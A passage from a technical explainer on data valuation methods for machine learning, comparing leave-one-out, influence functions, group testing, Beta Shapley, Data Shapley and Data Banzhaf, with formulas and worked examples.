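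The sums were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The correlations were also high for groups that arose naturally, ranging from 0.77 to 0.86 across types of text in a collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence on the model's performance. So the sum of individual scores may be good enough for ranking large contributors, even where it misestimates the size of the effects.

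Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this success. They constructed artificial datasets in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs or little correlation, so the success must depend on some property of real data or of these models. All the models were also simple ones whose training has a single best solution. Neural network tests that delete random 1% portions of the data provide little evidence about redundancy, because a given group of five copies would be deleted together only about once in ten billion draws.

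Lee and colleagues deleted whole groups from a neural network's training data. When they removed all the worked arithmetic examples from eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, against 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. In their windows, these examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero, which would have suggested that the group hardly mattered. The much longer training in the deletion experiment may explain part of the difference, and the worked examples also shared the format of the test problems.

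Adding up scores is especially risky when someone searches for the group with the largest effect. Hu and colleagues show two ways this search fails, even with exact LOO scores. In amplification, a cluster of similar examples has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' scores, as with the five copies. In cancellation, two examples each have a positive effect when deleted alone, but deleting both has less effect than deleting only one of them. In their analysis, recalculating the scores after each deletion avoids the cancellation error. It can't reliably solve amplification, because the first step still picks the example with the largest individual effect, which may not belong to the cluster.

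Influence functions add another error because they leave out the division by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Removing an example with a leverage of 0.5 has twice the estimated effect. Hu and colleagues show that the estimates can therefore fail to identify even the single most influential example in a linear regression, where many researchers had considered them accurate.

A small group may have a large effect without anything being wrong with it. A dataset of 1,000 examples contains more than eight trillion groups of five, so the most influential one will probably have a large effect even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a test for linear regression that accounts for this. The test sets the suspicious group aside, divides the remaining data into blocks and finds the most influential group in each. It uses these groups to estimate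 how large the maximum influence should be by chance.

If extreme values are common and the group has a fixed size, the maximum influence follows a Fréchet distribution, in which very large influence is not especially rare. If extreme values are rare, or if the group grows with the dataset but more slowly, it follows a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of large influence falls off quickly. An effect that is unremarkable in income data may therefore be suspicious in data on body height. One application is to the finding that rugged terrain generally holds back economic development, but not in Africa. That finding may rest on two small island nations.

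### LOO and Shapley compared mathematically

Jia, Wu and colleagues, in *Scalability vs. Utility* (2021), proved two results that favour Shapley values over LOO. The first concerns a classifier that looks up the K training examples most similar to a test case. Its utility is the share of these neighbours with the correct label. Deleting one of them brings in the next nearest example, so its LOO score is 1/K if it has the right label and its replacement doesn't, −1/K if the reverse is true, and zero otherwise. All examples outside the K nearest score zero. With K = 5 and 1,000 training examples, at least 995 score zero for any one test case.

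Jia and colleagues then asked whether the higher-scoring of two examples would also add more, on average, to a random set of other data. They proved that this holds for any two examples with different Shapley values, but for LOO only when both are among the K nearest. LOO falls short mainly because it leaves so many examples tied at zero. The criterion also suits Shapley values better because it is based on random sets of data. The zeros are correct for someone who has a fixed dataset and wants to know what a deletion would do to the classifier.

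The second result concerns differentially private training. Suppose the privacy guarantee limits how much one example can change the utility to b(k) when the algorithm trains on about k examples. With N examples, no LOO score can exceed b(N − 1), and no Shapley value can exceed the average of b(1) to b(N − 1). Privacy guarantees are typically weaker for small datasets, so the limit on Shapley values is higher. For example, if b(k) were 1/k and the dataset had 1,001 examples, LOO scores could be at most 0.001 and Shapley values at most about 0.0075. Jia and colleagues extend the result to stable learning algorithms in general.

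They conclude that Shapley values are more likely to separate good data from bad. But the theorem gives only upper limits on the scores, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the scores are larger or further apart. A more serious problem for LOO is that differential privacy and stability both require that no single example matters much to a model trained on the full dataset, so the better an algorithm meets these standards, the less effect there is for LOO to measure.

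## The case for small coalitions: group testing and Beta Shapley

An example that hardly changes a model trained on the full dataset may have a large effect on a model trained on a small part of it. Finding that effect requires choosing which groups to test, a problem that mathematicians first studied for blood tests. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) described a way to screen American army recruits for syphilis with fewer laboratory tests. The laboratory mixes blood from s men and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, none of them is infected. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

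When a share q of the men are infected, a pool of s is positive with probability 1 − (1−q)^s. The expected number of tests per man is therefore

1/s + 1 − (1−q)^s

The first term is each man's share of the pooled test, and the rest is the chance that he needs a second one. With q = 1% and s = 11, this comes to 0.09 + 0.10, or about 0.20, so pooling saves about 80% of the tests. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) shows that the best pool size for rare infections is close to 1/√q. Pooling saves less when infection is common. At a prevalence of 15%, Dorfman's best pools contain three men and require 72% as many tests as testing everyone separately. At 30%, they require 99%.

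Pooling works because a single man's result is almost always negative, and a result that everyone expects provides little information. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, measure this information in bits. A test with two possible results provides at most one bit, and only when both results are equally likely. At a prevalence of 1%, pools of different sizes compare as follows:

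| Men in the pool | Chance of a positive result | Average information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.48 |
| 35 | 30% | 0.88 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.06 |

A test of 500 men provides less information than a test of one, because it is almost certain to be positive. Dorfman's best pools are much smaller than 69 because his method follows a positive result with one extra test for every man in the pool. Methods that split a positive pool into smaller ones can start with larger pools. The scheme in *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* starts with pools of 35 and needs 0.12 tests per person. No error-free method can average fewer than 0.08, the number of bits needed to describe one person's status. *Near-Optimal Pool Testing under Urgency Constraints* (2021) explains this limit.

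The same reasoning applies to coalitions. Suppose that 50 training examples teach the same fact and a model needs only one of them to get a test case right. If each example enters a coalition with probability p, the model gets the case right with probability 1 − (1−p)^50, which has the same form as Dorfman's formula. The result is most uncertain when p is about 1.4%, which gives a coalition of about 14 examples from a dataset of 1,000. A coalition of half the data is practically certain to contain at least one of the 50, so we learn almost nothing about them by training on it.

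As with marginal contributions, this favours small coalitions only when the data are redundant. If the model needs five particular examples together, the result is most uncertain at p = 87%. The analogy with blood tests is also limited because an example's effect depends on the rest of the coalition, whereas whether a person is infected doesn't depend on which pool their blood goes into.

### Dilution

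Dorfman also considered measuring the impurity of batches of chemicals. A mixture's impurity is the average of its parts' impurities, so a batch that is 10 percentage points more impure than the others raises the impurity of a pool of five by 2 points, but a pool of 100 by only 0.1.

Training data become diluted in a similar way. Take the simplest possible model, which predicts a number by averaging its training examples. The examples vary around a true mean with a variance of 1, and the utility is minus the expected squared error on new cases. After training on j examples, the error is 1 + 1/j on average. The 1 is unavoidable, and the 1/j comes from having only j examples. One more typical example therefore improves the utility by

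1/j − 1/(j+1) = 1/(j(j+1))

That is 1/110 for a coalition of ten and 1/10,100 for a coalition of 100. The effect shrinks roughly as 1/j². Kwon and Zou give the same rate for models whose utility is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answers.

Examples differ, of course. If an example lies at a distance d from the true mean, its average marginal contribution to coalitions of j others is

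(2 + 1/j − d²) / (j+1)²

An example close to the mean helps and a distant one harms, but in both cases the effect is much larger in small coalitions.

The decline can be slower. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives an effect proportional to 1/k for a dataset that joins k others, when the dataset differs from the others in a direction that matters for the utility. For example, if the patients in a hospital's training data are younger than the patients the hospital wants to make predictions for, an older patient's record moves the model in a useful direction by an amount proportional to 1/k.

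At these rates, Data Shapley already mostly measures what happens in small coalitions. If the training set has 1,000 examples and an example's effect falls as 1/k, about half of its Shapley value comes from coalitions of 1 to 23 others, though those sizes have only 2.3% of the weight. If the effect falls as 1/k², coalitions of one other example supply about 61% of the value. (Both figures leave out the empty coalition, where the formulas don't apply.) Larger coalitions add little to the score, but each size can add noise.

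### Estimating Shapley values by group testing

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses group testing to estimate Shapley values. Each test trains a model on a random coalition and measures its utility. The aim is to use every test result for all n examples at once.

Their method starts from the difference between two examples' scores. Write φᵢ for the Shapley value of example i. Then

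φᵢ − φⱼ = 1/(n−1) · Σ [U(S with i) − U(S with j)] / C(n−2, |S|)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. In words, take a coalition without either example, add i to it, and compare the result with adding j instead. Average these differences within each coalition size, and then average over the n − 1 possible sizes. The utility of S itself has dropped out of the formula, because it counts equally against both examples. So has the utility of S with both examples, which counts equally for both.

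The estimator then works as follows:

1. Draw a coalition size k from 1 to n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n−k).
2. Draw a random coalition of that size, train a model on it and record the utility.
3. Repeat this T times. For each example, add up the utilities of all the coalitions that contained it and multiply the sum by Z/T, where Z = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).
4. Subtract j's total from i's total to estimate φᵢ − φⱼ. Coalitions with both examples cancel out, and those with neither never entered the totals.
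5. Add the same amount to every total, so that they sum to the utility of the full dataset. The results are the estimated Shapley values.

The last step uses the efficiency axiom and assumes that the utility of no data is zero. Jia and colleagues state this step more loosely, accepting any scores that have the right sum and match every estimated difference to within a tolerance.

The formula gives the correct difference between A and D on the four-example dataset from the first section. Adding A to the empty coalition gives an accuracy of 81% and adding D gives 71%, a difference of 10 points. If the coalition contains exactly one of B and C, adding A gives 88% and adding D gives 95%, a difference of −7. If it contains both, adding either gives 95%, a difference of 0. The average of 10, −7 and 0 is 1, which matches the difference between A's Shapley value of 11.5 and D's of 10.5. The four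 values must add up to 45 points, the gain from 50% to 95%, and A, B and C each score one point more than D, so D's value must be 10.5.

The size probabilities in the first step are symmetric, so they don't favor small coalitions over large ones. With 100 examples, the estimator draws coalitions of size 1 and size 99 equally often, each about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50. Even with this sampling, the method estimates the ordinary Shapley value, which gives every coalition size equal weight.

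The uneven sampling corrects for the fact that some coalition sizes are useful more often than others. A test helps to compare i with j only if the coalition contains exactly one of them. For a coalition of size k, the chance of this is 2k(n−k)/(n(n−1)). With 100 examples, that is 2% for a coalition of one or 99, and about 50% for a coalition of 50. Drawing sizes one and 99 about 25 times as often as size 50 exactly offsets this difference, so the useful tests are spread evenly over all sizes, as the formula requires.

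### How much each test contributes

The usual alternative is permutation sampling, which puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in utility. Each utility then helps score at most two examples, the one just added and the next one. Permutation sampling is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy with on the order of n² log n trainings. Jia and colleagues proved that group testing needs only on the order of n(log n)². On a set of dog and fish photographs enlarged with duplicates, group testing was several orders of magnitude faster than permutation sampling when there were many examples.

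This advantage has been hard to reproduce. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, report that several later studies, including their own, found no clear improvement in accuracy over permutation sampling. Every test result enters the calculation for many examples, but they calculated that only a fraction 2/Z of the tests are useful for comparing a given pair. That fraction is 19% for 100 examples, 13% for 1,000 and 7% for a million.

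The useful tests are also noisy. With 1,000 examples, Z is about 15. If most coalitions have a utility of about 0.9, each useful test adds or subtracts about 13.5 in the estimate of a difference, while the average Shapley value is only 0.0009. A very large number of these terms must cancel before the estimate is accurate. Permutation sampling measures the change in utility when one example joins a coalition, so the other members' contribution mostly cancels before any averaging. Wang and Jia give this as the reason permutation sampling does well when n is small.

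They also simplified the method by adding an imaginary example that never changes the utility. Its Shapley value is zero and its presence doesn't affect the other scores, so the difference between a real example and the imaginary one is the real example's score. This removes the last step of the procedure and halves the number of tests that their analysis requires. It doesn't solve the problem of uninformative tests. (Another response is to assume that only a few examples matter and fit a sparse regression to the results from random subsets.)

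### Signal and noise

Jia and colleagues sampled coalitions differently but kept the Shapley weights, whereas Kwon and Zou argue for changing the weights. Their argument uses the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of an example's expected marginal contribution divided by its standard deviation. If this ratio is low for large coalitions, a score that gives them less weight should distinguish examples better.

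They consider one fixed example and n − 1 others drawn at random from a population. For each coalition size, they average the example's marginal contributions over all coalitions that can be formed from those others. This average still varies, because another draw from the population would give a different dataset. Their theorem states that its variance is approximately

j²ζ₁/n

when n is large, where j is the size of the coalition after the example joins. The quantity ζ₁ (zeta) measures how much the expected marginal contribution depends on the identity of a single other member.

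The theorem requires that j = o(√n), meaning that j becomes negligible compared with √n as the dataset grows. It also requires that ζⱼ/(jζ₁) stays bounded, where ζⱼ is the variance of the marginal contribution to one random coalition. Kwon and Zou did not prove that the second condition holds in machine learning, but they found it plausible in simulations with linear and logistic regression.

The variance in the formula depends on j through both the factor j² and ζ₁. Each member matters less in a larger coalition, so ζ₁ usually shrinks as j grows, and the variance then doesn't grow as fast as j². If the expected contribution falls as 1/j², the signal-to-noise ratio still falls as long as ζ₁ shrinks more slowly than 1/j⁶.

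The averaging model above illustrates this. Suppose one example lies three standard deviations from the true mean, perhaps because of a typing error, and the other 1,000 examples follow a normal distribution. The table gives the outlier's marginal contribution, averaged over all coalitions of each size.

| Other examples in the coalition | Expected value | Standard deviation between datasets | Chance that the average is positive |
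|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.057 | 0.016 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | −0.00069 | 0.0019 | 36% |
| 1,000 (LOO) | −0.000007 | 0.00019 | 48% |

Here the standard deviation falls as coalitions grow, but the expected value falls much faster. With coalitions of ten, the bad example almost always gets a negative score, but LOO gives it a positive score in nearly half of all datasets. This happens when the average of the other examples is slightly too low and the bad example is too high, or the reverse, so its error pulls the model in the right direction.

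These positive scores correctly measure what a deletion would do. The variation in the table comes from differences between datasets, not from measurement error. Whether it counts as noise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a deletion would affect this particular dataset should include it, while someone looking for typing errors would do better to average it out.

Sampling also adds noise, since nobody can train on every coalition. In the same model, if each coalition is a fresh draw from the population, it takes about 31 random coalitions of ten examples to get the bad example's average effect two standard errors below zero, but about 295 coalitions of 100. Training on ten examples usually takes less compute as well.

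The theorem doesn't settle the question for large coalitions. With 1,001 examples, √n is about 32, and Data Shapley puts about 97% of its weight on coalitions larger than that. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Beta(16,1) either. The average coalition under Beta(16,1) contains about 6% of the data, and any fixed percentage of the data becomes much larger than √n as n grows.

The evidence on larger coalitions comes from simulations. Kwon and Zou generated datasets of 500 examples for one regression and one classification problem, and the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as coalitions grew. They also compared correctly and wrongly labelled examples in four classification datasets of 200 examples each. The two groups had clearly different marginal contributions in small coalitions, but above a size of 150 their confidence bands overlapped in every dataset. The datasets were small and the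 models simple, so the results may not carry over to neural networks trained on millions of examples.

### The Beta weights

To put more weight on small coalitions, Kwon and Zou gave up the efficiency axiom. They argue that the sum of the scores is unimportant in machine learning, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The sum matters more to someone dividing a fixed amount of money. Tamine and colleagues describe Beta Shapley as a way to reduce the effect of noisy marginal contributions.

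The weight that Beta(α, β) gives to all coalitions of size s together can be written without the beta function:

wₛ = C(n−1, s) · [β(β+1)…(β+s−1)] · [α(α+1)…(α+n−2−s)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)…(α+β+n−2)]

The first bracket has s factors, the second has n − 1 − s, and an empty bracket equals 1. In practice it is easier to calculate w₀ and then go from each size to the next:

wₛ₊₁ = wₛ · (n−1−s)(s+β) / ((s+1)(n−2−s+α))

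For the dataset with four examples, Beta(16,1) gives the empty coalition a weight of w₀ = 16/19, or 84%. Coalitions of one, two and three examples get total weights of 14%, 1.7% and 0.1%, so the ranking depends mostly on what each example adds to the empty coalition.

In a dataset of 1,001 examples, the weights fall more gradually. Beta(16,1) gives the empty coalition about 16 times its Shapley weight, and coalitions of 100 about 3.3 times theirs. The two weights are equal for coalitions of about 170, and coalitions of 500 get about a two-thousandth of their Shapley weight. Beta(16,1) puts half of its total weight on coalitions of about 42 or fewer examples. Beta(4,1) favors small coalitions less strongly, with half of its weight on coalitions of up to about 159.

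Kwon and Zou estimate these scores by drawing every coalition size equally often and multiplying each marginal contribution by the weight for its size. For Beta(16,1), most of the training runs therefore use coalitions with very little weight. If marginal contributions varied equally at every size, this method would need about eight times as many draws for the same precision as one that chose sizes in proportion to their weights. But it can reuse the same draws for every choice of α and β. In their experiments, Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) did well at finding wrong labels and choosing subsets for training.

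With α and β fixed, the average coalition is a fixed share of the data. Beta(16,1) coalitions average 59 examples when there are 1,000 others, but about 59,000 when there are a million. To keep the average at 59, α would have to rise to about 17,000. This growth matters because of another result in Kwon and Zou's paper. For a broad class of smooth statistical estimators, they measured an example's effect on the fitted parameters instead of on accuracy. As the dataset grows, the Beta Shapley version of this effect, suitably rescaled, approaches the influence function, which is also the standard approximation to LOO. So for these estimators the choice between Beta(16,1) and LOO eventually stops mattering, although Kwon and Zou don't know how quickly.

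### Starting data and additional data

Even if large coalitions dilute an example's effect, the smallest ones may not work best. Kwon and Zou tried a score that uses only coalitions of one other example, and it found wrong labels less well than Beta(16,1). They explain that training often fails with so few examples. A classifier can't learn to separate two classes if it has seen only one. When both classes are equally common, a random coalition of five contains only one class about 6% of the time, while a coalition of one always does. Some learning algorithms can't run on single-class coalitions, so whoever computes the score has to choose a utility for those coalitions.

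Rare classes cause problems at larger coalition sizes too. Suppose 10 of the other 1,000 examples are wolves. About 62% of Beta(16,1) coalitions then contain no wolves. A photograph of a husky that looks like a wolf may be very useful for teaching a model the difference, but only if the model has also seen wolves, so the photograph's marginal contribution to those coalitions won't reflect that use.

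A more basic difficulty is that an example can have different values as starting data and as additional data, even when training works perfectly. In the averaging model, the formula above implies that an example 1.5 standard deviations from the true mean will, on average, help coalitions of up to three others, make no difference to coalitions of four, and harm larger ones. Data Shapley and Beta(16,1) would both give this example a positive expected score, even without counting the empty coalition, because its benefit to the smallest coalitions outweighs the much smaller harm to larger ones.

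That score is reasonable for someone starting from nothing. But a hospital that already has 50,000 X-rays and is considering another 1,000 needs to know what the new ones would add to its collection, and a score based on small coalitions can even have the wrong sign.

Kwon and Zou's own experiments with adding and removing data are consistent with this. When they started with ten random examples and added others, highest-scoring first, accuracy rose fastest with Beta(16,1). When they started with the full dataset and removed the lowest-scoring examples first, Data Shapley did slightly better than the other scores, which they attribute to its greater weight on large coalitions.

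## The case for averaging over all coalitions: Shapley and Banzhaf values

An example's marginal contribution to a small coalition measures its value as starting data, and its contribution to a large one measures its value as additional data. Someone who cares about both can average over all coalitions. Data Shapley gives equal total weight to each coalition size, while Data Banzhaf gives equal weight to each coalition.

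In a dataset of 1,001 examples, a given example can join one empty coalition and about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ coalitions of 500. Data Shapley gives the empty coalition as much weight as all the coalitions of 500 combined, whereas Data Banzhaf gives it only as much as a single one of them, which is negligible. The Banzhaf weights centre on a size of 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so in practice the score measures an example's contribution only to random subsets of about half the data.

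Both scores come from models of voting. The Banzhaf value is the chance that one person's vote changes the result if everyone else decides by tossing a coin. According to Wang and Jia, Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later. The Shapley value is the chance that a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join in random order. Adding voters one at a time resembles growing a dataset from nothing to its full size.

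Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ greatly for a classifier that uses the five most similar training examples. The 100th nearest example to a test case can affect the prediction only if fewer than five of the 99 nearer ones are in the coalition. In the random order used for Shapley values, the chance of this is 5%, because the example has to be among the first five of the 100 to arrive. With the coin tosses used for Banzhaf values, the chance is about 6 in 10²⁴. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that noise points added to a dataset for such a classifier had Banzhaf values of zero and did not change the Banzhaf values of the original examples. The noise points' Shapley values were not zero, and the total Shapley value of the original examples fell by more than 25%.

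### Sharing a fixed sum

The original examples lost value because Shapley values always add up to the same total, the utility of the full dataset minus that of no data. This property, called the efficiency axiom, holds because, in any order of arrival, each example's gain starts where the previous one ended. If A, B, C and D from the four-example dataset arrive in that order, accuracy rises from 50% to 81%, 88% and 95% and then stays there, so the gains are 31, 7, 7 and 0 points. If D arrives first, followed by A, B and C, the gains are 21, 24, 0 and 0. Every order gives gains that add up to 45 points, so their averages do too.

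No other semivalue has this property. Let pₛ be the weight on a single coalition of s others, and add up the scores of all n examples. The utility of a coalition with t members appears t times with a plus sign, once for each member as the last to join. It also appears n − t times with a minus sign, once for each outsider who could join next. Apart from the empty and full sets, these terms must cancel, which requires

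t · pₜ₋₁ = (n − t) · pₜ

There are (n − t)/t times as many coalitions of size t as of size t − 1, so the total weights on the two sizes must be equal. This holds for every t, which gives the Shapley weighting.

Suppose a buyer has $45,000 to divide among the four contributors, at $1,000 per point. The Shapley values give $11,500 each to A, B and C and $10,500 to D, for a total of $45,000. The Banzhaf values add up to $39,000, the LOO scores to $0, and the Beta(16,1) scores to about $104,000.

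The buyer could rescale the Banzhaf values to fit the budget, but then linearity no longer holds, and the contributors' pay would depend on how the buyer grouped the test cases. Suppose one test case needs any one of five duplicates, another needs a sixth example, and each case is worth $1. If the buyer rescales the scores for each case separately, each duplicate earns 20 cents and the sixth example earns $1. If the buyer adds the scores for both cases before rescaling, each duplicate earns 9.5 cents and the sixth example earns $1.52.

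Critics of the efficiency axiom reply that most uses of data valuation don't involve dividing a fixed sum. Kwon and Zou point out that a ranking doesn't depend on the sum of the values, and Wang and Jia add that utility is usually accuracy, which has no direct relation to money. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) likewise associates Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values with ranking, and Shapley values with fair compensation.

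Even for compensation, the efficiency axiom guarantees only that the shares add up to the total value. If payments matched Shapley values, a contributor with a negative value would owe the buyer money. Ghorbani and Zou call their method equitable but don't propose paying people exactly by their scores, because the scores leave out factors such as privacy and what the data mean to the contributor.

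### Permutation sampling and truncation

Permutation sampling, the usual way to estimate Shapley values, averages the gain from adding each example over many random orders of the examples. Each order of n examples takes n trainings, so a thousand orders of 1,000 examples take a million trainings.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by truncating each order. They resample the test set to estimate how much accuracy varies by chance, and base a tolerance on that estimate. Once a coalition's utility is within the tolerance of the full dataset's, they assign all later examples in that order a marginal contribution of zero. With an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 test cases, the chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the tolerance is one standard deviation and random coalitions of 250 examples reach 89.5%, the method rarely trains on larger coalitions.

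Truncated scores still add up to almost the right total, because the tolerance limits how much utility remains to be shared, but individual scores can change more. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests on artificial data, computing only the first 25% of each order gave rankings that had a correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. Truncated scores also had correlations of at least 0.98 with exact Shapley values, but these tests used datasets of 4 to 14 examples, so they provide little evidence about late contributions in large datasets.

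Truncation removes much more of some kinds of influence than others. In the test case with five related examples, stopping at 25% of the data preserves 76% of each example's Shapley value if any one of them is enough, but only 0.1% if the model needs all five. The tolerance doesn't protect such a group, because one test case in 1,000 changes accuracy by only 0.1 points. Li and Yu note that stopping every order at the same position estimates a different score from the Shapley value. In practice, a heavily truncated Data Shapley is a score based on small coalitions.

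*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out coalitions according to their members rather than their size. For each test case, the method identifies the training examples that can affect the prediction, such as those in the same leaf of a decision tree, and trains only on subsets of these. If no other example has any effect, the Shapley values stay exactly the same. Otherwise, the error in an example's score is at most half the total amount by which the excluded examples can change its marginal contributions. The factor is one half because each excluded example comes before the scored example in half of all orders.

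### Shapley values with many contributors

The weights on small coalitions also determine how Shapley values behave as the number of contributors grows. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, from July 2026, follows one dataset while more and more others join. The dataset's effect on a coalition of k others is proportional to 1/k, as described above, and averaging it over all coalition sizes gives

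Shapley value of dataset i ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) · cᵢ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I−1)) / I

- I is the number of datasets.
- nᵢ is the size of dataset i, and n̄ is the average size of the others.
- cᵢ measures how much the dataset differs from the others in ways that affect the utility. It is positive if the difference helps.

For 1,000 datasets of equal size, the last factor is about 0.0075. The formula's value shrinks in proportion to log(I)/I and its error in proportion to 1/I, so the relative error falls only as 1/log(I). It halves when the number of datasets grows from a thousand to a million.

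The error includes the contribution to the empty coalition, which can be as large as the rest of the error. Suppose cᵢ is 5 percentage points of accuracy and the dataset on its own raises accuracy by 40 points. The main term is then about 0.037 points, and the empty coalition adds another 0.04 points. This may help explain why Diehl and Wilson found Shapley rankings particularly sensitive to the choice of utility for small coalitions.

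Small scores also require precise estimates. If cᵢ is 1, an error of 0.01 exceeds the whole score in the formula. The paper's guarantee that the relative error vanishes as datasets are added requires the number of sampled orders to grow faster than I²/(log I)², which is about 21,000 for 1,000 datasets. The guarantee is pessimistic, since the error fell faster than the theory predicted in a simulation with up to 3,500 datasets. Most coalitions in a random order are large, and marginal contributions to them vary little. The theory assumes independent data sources and a utility that depends smoothly on the mixture of data, so it may not describe a neural network's accuracy.

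### Shapley values from a single training run

Ghorbani and Zou also tried a faster method that makes one pass through the data in each random order, updating the model on one example at a time, and credits each example with the change in performance after its update. On two image datasets with wrong labels, the method's scores correlated at about 0.6 with those from truncated permutation sampling.

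*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses only the run that produces the final model. A neural network learns in many steps, each using a small batch of examples. At each step, the coalitions are the subsets of the batch, and a coalition's value is how much the current model's loss on validation data would fall if the update used only those examples. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

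No extra training on these subsets is necessary, because a single step changes the model very little. With a second-order approximation, the Shapley value of example z at one step is

η · gᵥᵀg_z − (η²/2) · g_zᵀ H G

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- gᵥ and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the validation data and on example z.
- G is the sum of the gradients of all the examples in the batch, including z.
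- H is the Hessian of the validation loss.

The first term is the same whichever other members of the batch take part, so all semivalues would agree if it were the only term. The second term depends only on how often each other member is present, which is half the time under both Shapley and Banzhaf weights. The formula therefore gives both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. LOO within the batch would count the interactions with the other members twice as heavily.

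Copies in the same batch lower each other's scores through the second term. Copies in different batches can affect each other only through the model. Once the model has learned from one copy, the next usually has a smaller gradient, so the copy that comes first tends to get more credit. The method also ignores how an update changes the effects of later updates, which Ilyas and Engstrom's method includes by differentiating through the whole run.

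The scores add up to the total fall in validation loss, apart from the approximation error. In tests on GPT2, this error was generally below 10% for the first term alone and below 4% for both terms together. Computing the first term adds almost no time because, for each layer, the product of two gradients reduces to two much shorter products of numbers that training already calculates. Including the second term roughly doubles training time.

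Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-small, trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with all copyrighted content removed and 16 kinds of sources remaining. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages helped during the first few steps, then had a negative total score, and later had a total score near zero, so they had some value, but mainly as starting data. About 16% of the texts had negative scores over the whole run, and a new model trained without them needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

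The developer must choose the validation data before training starts, or save copies of the model during training and approximate the scores later. The fast calculations were designed for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common training method. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the approach to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

### The safety margin

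The main argument for Data Banzhaf concerns training noise, which can swap two examples in the ranking from one run to the next. Wang and Jia looked for the semivalue whose ranking withstands the most noise.

They start by excluding pairs of examples that are too similar to rank reliably. For two examples i and j, take all coalitions of k − 1 others and calculate the average of

U(S with i) − U(S with j)

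The pair is τ-distinguishable if this average is at least τ for every coalition size k from 1 to n − 1.

Next, imagine a list of the utilities of all 2ⁿ coalitions. Noise changes the numbers in the list, and its total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest total noise that can reverse the order of some τ-distinguishable pair. Wang and Jia proved the following margins:

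- LOO: τ
- Data Shapley: τ · (n−1) / √(1/C(n−2, 0) + 1/C(n−2, 1) + … + 1/C(n−2, n−2))
- Data Banzhaf: τ · 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

| Examples | LOO | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 20 | τ | 13τ | 512τ |
| 100 | τ | 70τ | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ τ |

Every published margin is too large by a factor of √2. For example, lowering one utility by τ/2 and raising another by τ/2 is enough to reverse a LOO ranking, and that noise has Euclidean norm τ/√2. Correcting the margins doesn't change how the scores compare.

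Data Banzhaf has the largest margin against noise because it weights all coalitions equally. Noise does the most damage when it falls on the coalitions with the most weight. A leave-one-out (LOO) ranking of two examples depends on only two utilities, and Data Shapley puts much of its weight on a few very small and very large coalitions, so noise in those utilities does a lot of damage.

### Reusing every model

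Data Banzhaf also has an unusually simple estimator. It draws random coalitions by tossing a coin for each example, trains a model on each coalition and records the coalition's utility. An example's estimated score is the average utility of the coalitions that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every model contributes to every example's score.

For the four-example dataset, we know the accuracy for all sixteen coalitions. The eight with D average 92% and the eight without D average 81.5%, so D's Banzhaf value is the difference, 10.5 percentage points. For A, the averages are 91.5% and 82%, so its value is 9.5 points.

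The method works because each coin toss is independent of the others. Coalitions with D and coalitions without D therefore contain the same mixture of other examples on average, so any systematic difference in utility comes from D. If every coalition size were equally likely, as in Data Shapley, coalitions with D would contain about two thirds of the data on average and those without it about one third, so the comparison would mostly measure the benefit of having more data. The group-testing estimator for Shapley values also reuses every model, but it needs large correction factors that make its results noisy.

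Wang and Jia proved that keeping every score's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² trainings. Estimating each example's score from separate coalitions takes about n times as many. Scores shrink as datasets grow, so ε has to shrink too, and the number of trainings grows faster with dataset size than the logarithm suggests.

The savings can still be very large. In the earlier illustration of training noise, deleting one of 1,000 examples changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and LOO needed about 800,000 trainings to reduce every score's standard error to that size. Suppose the effect is 0.02 points in coalitions of half the data, and accuracy varies between random halves with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With m trainings, the standard error of a Banzhaf score is then 2 · 0.3/√m. The same 900 trainings reduce it to 0.02 points for all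 1,000 examples.

### What the safety margin assumes

This saving doesn't depend on the safety margin. The margin is a weaker argument for the Banzhaf value than its exponential growth suggests, because that growth results largely from adding up noise over all coalitions. If every utility is wrong by the same small amount e, the total noise is e · 2^(n/2), which grows as fast as the Banzhaf margin.

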